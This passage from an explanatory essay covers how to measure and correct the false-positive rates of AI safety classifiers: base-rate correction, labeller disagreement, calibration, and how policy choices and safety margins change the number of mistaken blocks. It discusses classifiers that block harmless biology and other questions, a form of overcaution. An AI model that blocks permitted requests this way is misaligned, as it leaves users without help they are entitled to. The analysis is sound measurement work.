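
b = (a − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example, a is 1.094%, f is 1% and m is 5%, so b is 0.094% / 0.94, or 0.1%. The formula recovers the true count of 100 harmful items from the 1,094 items labelled harmful.

It works that well only because the example gives the error rates exactly. If the company thought f was 0.9%, it would estimate about 206 harmful items instead of 100. If it thought f was 1.1%, the estimate would be negative. To estimate f to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, it would need to test its labellers on about 38,000 items known to be harmless.

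Published studies have run into this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were below zero because the researchers estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations in which people later confirmed 23, so a was zero and the formula could never give a positive answer.

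*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when 1 − m − f is close to zero. At zero, labellers are equally likely to mark harmless and harmful items as harmful, so the labels give no information about the base rate.

Error rates must also be the same in the test sample and the full data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated an AI judge's error rates from 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. A safety team might likewise estimate f from ordinary traffic and then apply it to biology questions, where labellers could make many more mistakes.

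Collecting more labels doesn't help when people disagree about what is harmful, because the values of m and f then depend on whose standard is used. The DICES crowd rated many conversations safe that the experts rated unsafe. These count as misses by the crowd under the experts' standard, and as false positives by the experts under the crowd's. The formula gives a different base rate for each standard and doesn't determine which standard to use.

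The formula also fails when the people who check a classifier share its mistakes. Suppose a company uses the classifier's own flags as the labels and asks people to estimate its error rates. If those people make exactly the same mistakes as the classifier, it seems to have no errors, and the formula leaves the estimate at 1.094%, about eleven times the true rate.

Showing people the classifier's decision before they give their own can lead them to repeat its mistakes. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the AI judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards it. A company that asks staff to review a list of blocked requests has the same problem, because the staff know the classifier judged every request harmful.

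### Calibration when people disagree

Disagreement also complicates calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose 70% of people would call each request in a set harmful, and a classifier gives each one a 70% probability of being harmful. The usual test labels each request with the majority's answer, so every label is "harmful" and the classifier is counted as underconfident by 30 percentage points.

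In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) measured calibration error on a language task in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had 100 votes. A hypothetical classifier that reported the exact vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a real model that disagreed with the majority on 26% of the items, scored better, at 0.14.

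Temperature scaling, a common adjustment that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues recommend measuring this distance instead of calibration error. For a yes-or-no label, it is the difference between the classifier's probability and the share of people who voted yes.

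Earlier labellers had disagreed on these items, so the effect would be smaller on ordinary data. The task was also unrelated to safety, but the same arithmetic applies to any label that people vote on.

For a harm classifier, matching the votes may still be the wrong goal. The cost rule uses the probability that an event is harmful, which can differ greatly from the share of people who call it harmful. If 30% of people object to a rude joke, the joke doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of hurting anyone. A request that only one labeller in ten recognises as a step towards a weapon could be extremely dangerous. Thresholds based on votes are therefore better suited to classifying offensive language than to classifying requests about biology.

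### How a new policy changes the false-positive rate

A company can change its false-positive rate without changing the classifier, because the policy determines which blocks count as mistakes. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 of 100,000 requests. Of the blocked requests, 50 ask for help with a weapon, 200 concern dual-use research and 750 are ordinary biology questions. None of the other 99,000 requests belong to these groups.

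| What the policy restricts | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | 950 | 0.95% |
| Help with weapons and dual-use research | 750 | 0.75% |
| All biology | 0 | 0% |

The same people get the same blocks in each case. A company could therefore report fewer false positives just by restricting more subjects, so a published rate means little unless readers also know the policy it was measured against.

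New rules can also change what a system does. Sermanet and colleagues gave an AI model written rules for robots and asked whether various instructions broke them. To improve the rules, a language model invented situations where a rule would give a bad result, then amended it. Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation. Amending the law to tell the robot to minimise harm would allow the surgery.

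For one set of rules, amendments like this changed the system's decisions and raised their agreement with the unchanged human labels from 68.7% to 80.6%. When Anthropic rewrote its biology policy for Fable 5, it also retrained the classifier, so the 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't measure the effect of the new policy alone.

A system with a deliberate safety margin can follow its policy correctly and still block something harmless. Suppose a vessel can safely hold 60 bar and engineers set the trip at 48. A shutdown at 50 bar is correct by the plant's rules, even though the vessel was not about to burst. Similarly, a classifier that blocks a harmless question inside its safety margin is doing what the company intended, but the user still doesn't get an answer.

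A company could publish both the share of harmless requests it blocks, which would show the burden on users, and the share of permitted requests it blocks, which would show how accurately the classifier follows the policy. If the first rate is high and the second is low, a more accurate classifier would help little unless the company also narrowed the margin. The plant can measure both limits in bar, but people have to judge where a company's margin begins and ends, and they may disagree about that too.

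### Remedies for contested labels

One remedy is to train a classifier to predict the spread of people's ratings instead of a single label. This preserves minority views but requires many ratings per item. If 30% of all possible labellers would call an item harmful, a majority of five randomly chosen labellers would call it harmful about 16% of the time. Five ratings are therefore too few to estimate the spread for one item. With about 100 ratings, as in DICES, the estimate would usually be within nine percentage points of the true share, at roughly 20 times the cost.

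The company would still have to decide whose ratings should count. In a method called jury learning, moderators choose the mix of people whose predicted opinions decide each case. In a test described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the moderators' choices changed 14% of decisions about toxic comments.

Users can also choose their own standard. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning a toxicity classifier to each person improved accuracy by 86% on average. Letting users choose makes sense for comments they would rather not see, but not for help with weapons, because a user who wanted that help would choose the most lenient setting.

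A separate "controversial" class requires fewer ratings. Qwen3Guard, a set of safety classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, so each operator can choose whether to block the middle group. The middle group also lets a company report the share of mistaken blocks as a range. If 1,000 blocks include 100 harmless requests, 300 controversial ones and 600 harmful ones, between 10% and 40% are mistaken. However, a company could put every difficult case in the middle group and leave the decision to its customers.

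Experts can settle disagreements that come from carelessness or a lack of specialist knowledge. In DICES, one expert labelled each conversation and a group of five verified the label. Sending experts only the disputed items saves money, but they never see the items that every labeller got wrong. Experts can't settle differences in values, though their decisions can make a label look more certain than it is.

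Reporting rates separately for each group of labellers would show such differences. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some conversations that the majority had labelled safe. They suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that a model flags anything one of these groups considers harmful. The added rules can only make a conversation more likely to count as unsafe, so they would reduce misses by one group's standard and increase false positives by another's.

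Small groups also give uncertain results. For example, only 13 of the 104 people whose DICES ratings the researchers kept were multiracial. For a biology classifier, comparing working biologists with biosecurity specialists would probably be more useful than comparing age groups.

Appeals let operators supply the missing context. A biologist can explain what an experiment is for, and a programmer can show that a colleague approved a deletion. But reviewers need time to check these explanations, and a dishonest user can invent one. Appeals also give a poor estimate of the false-positive rate, because many people reword a request or give up instead of appealing. Suppose 900 of 1,000 blocks are mistaken, but people appeal only 5% of those mistakes. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the company would learn of 45 mistakes.

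Operators have an interest in the labels because they benefit from fewer stops. A programmer who wants to finish a task has a reason to call a block mistaken, and Google's measure of "effective" false positives, which counts any report that developers ignore, would include that block even if nobody checked the programmer's opinion. The company that runs the classifier also has an interest in the labels, because it looks better if it records fewer mistakes.

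A plant manager has a similar incentive to call a shutdown spurious, but the pressure record can prove the manager wrong. To check an AI classifier's blocks, a company could pay outside labellers the same amount whatever they decide, and mix blocked requests with similar ones that got through, without telling the labellers which are which. The labellers might still disagree about what is harmful, but the classifier's decision would not influence their answers.
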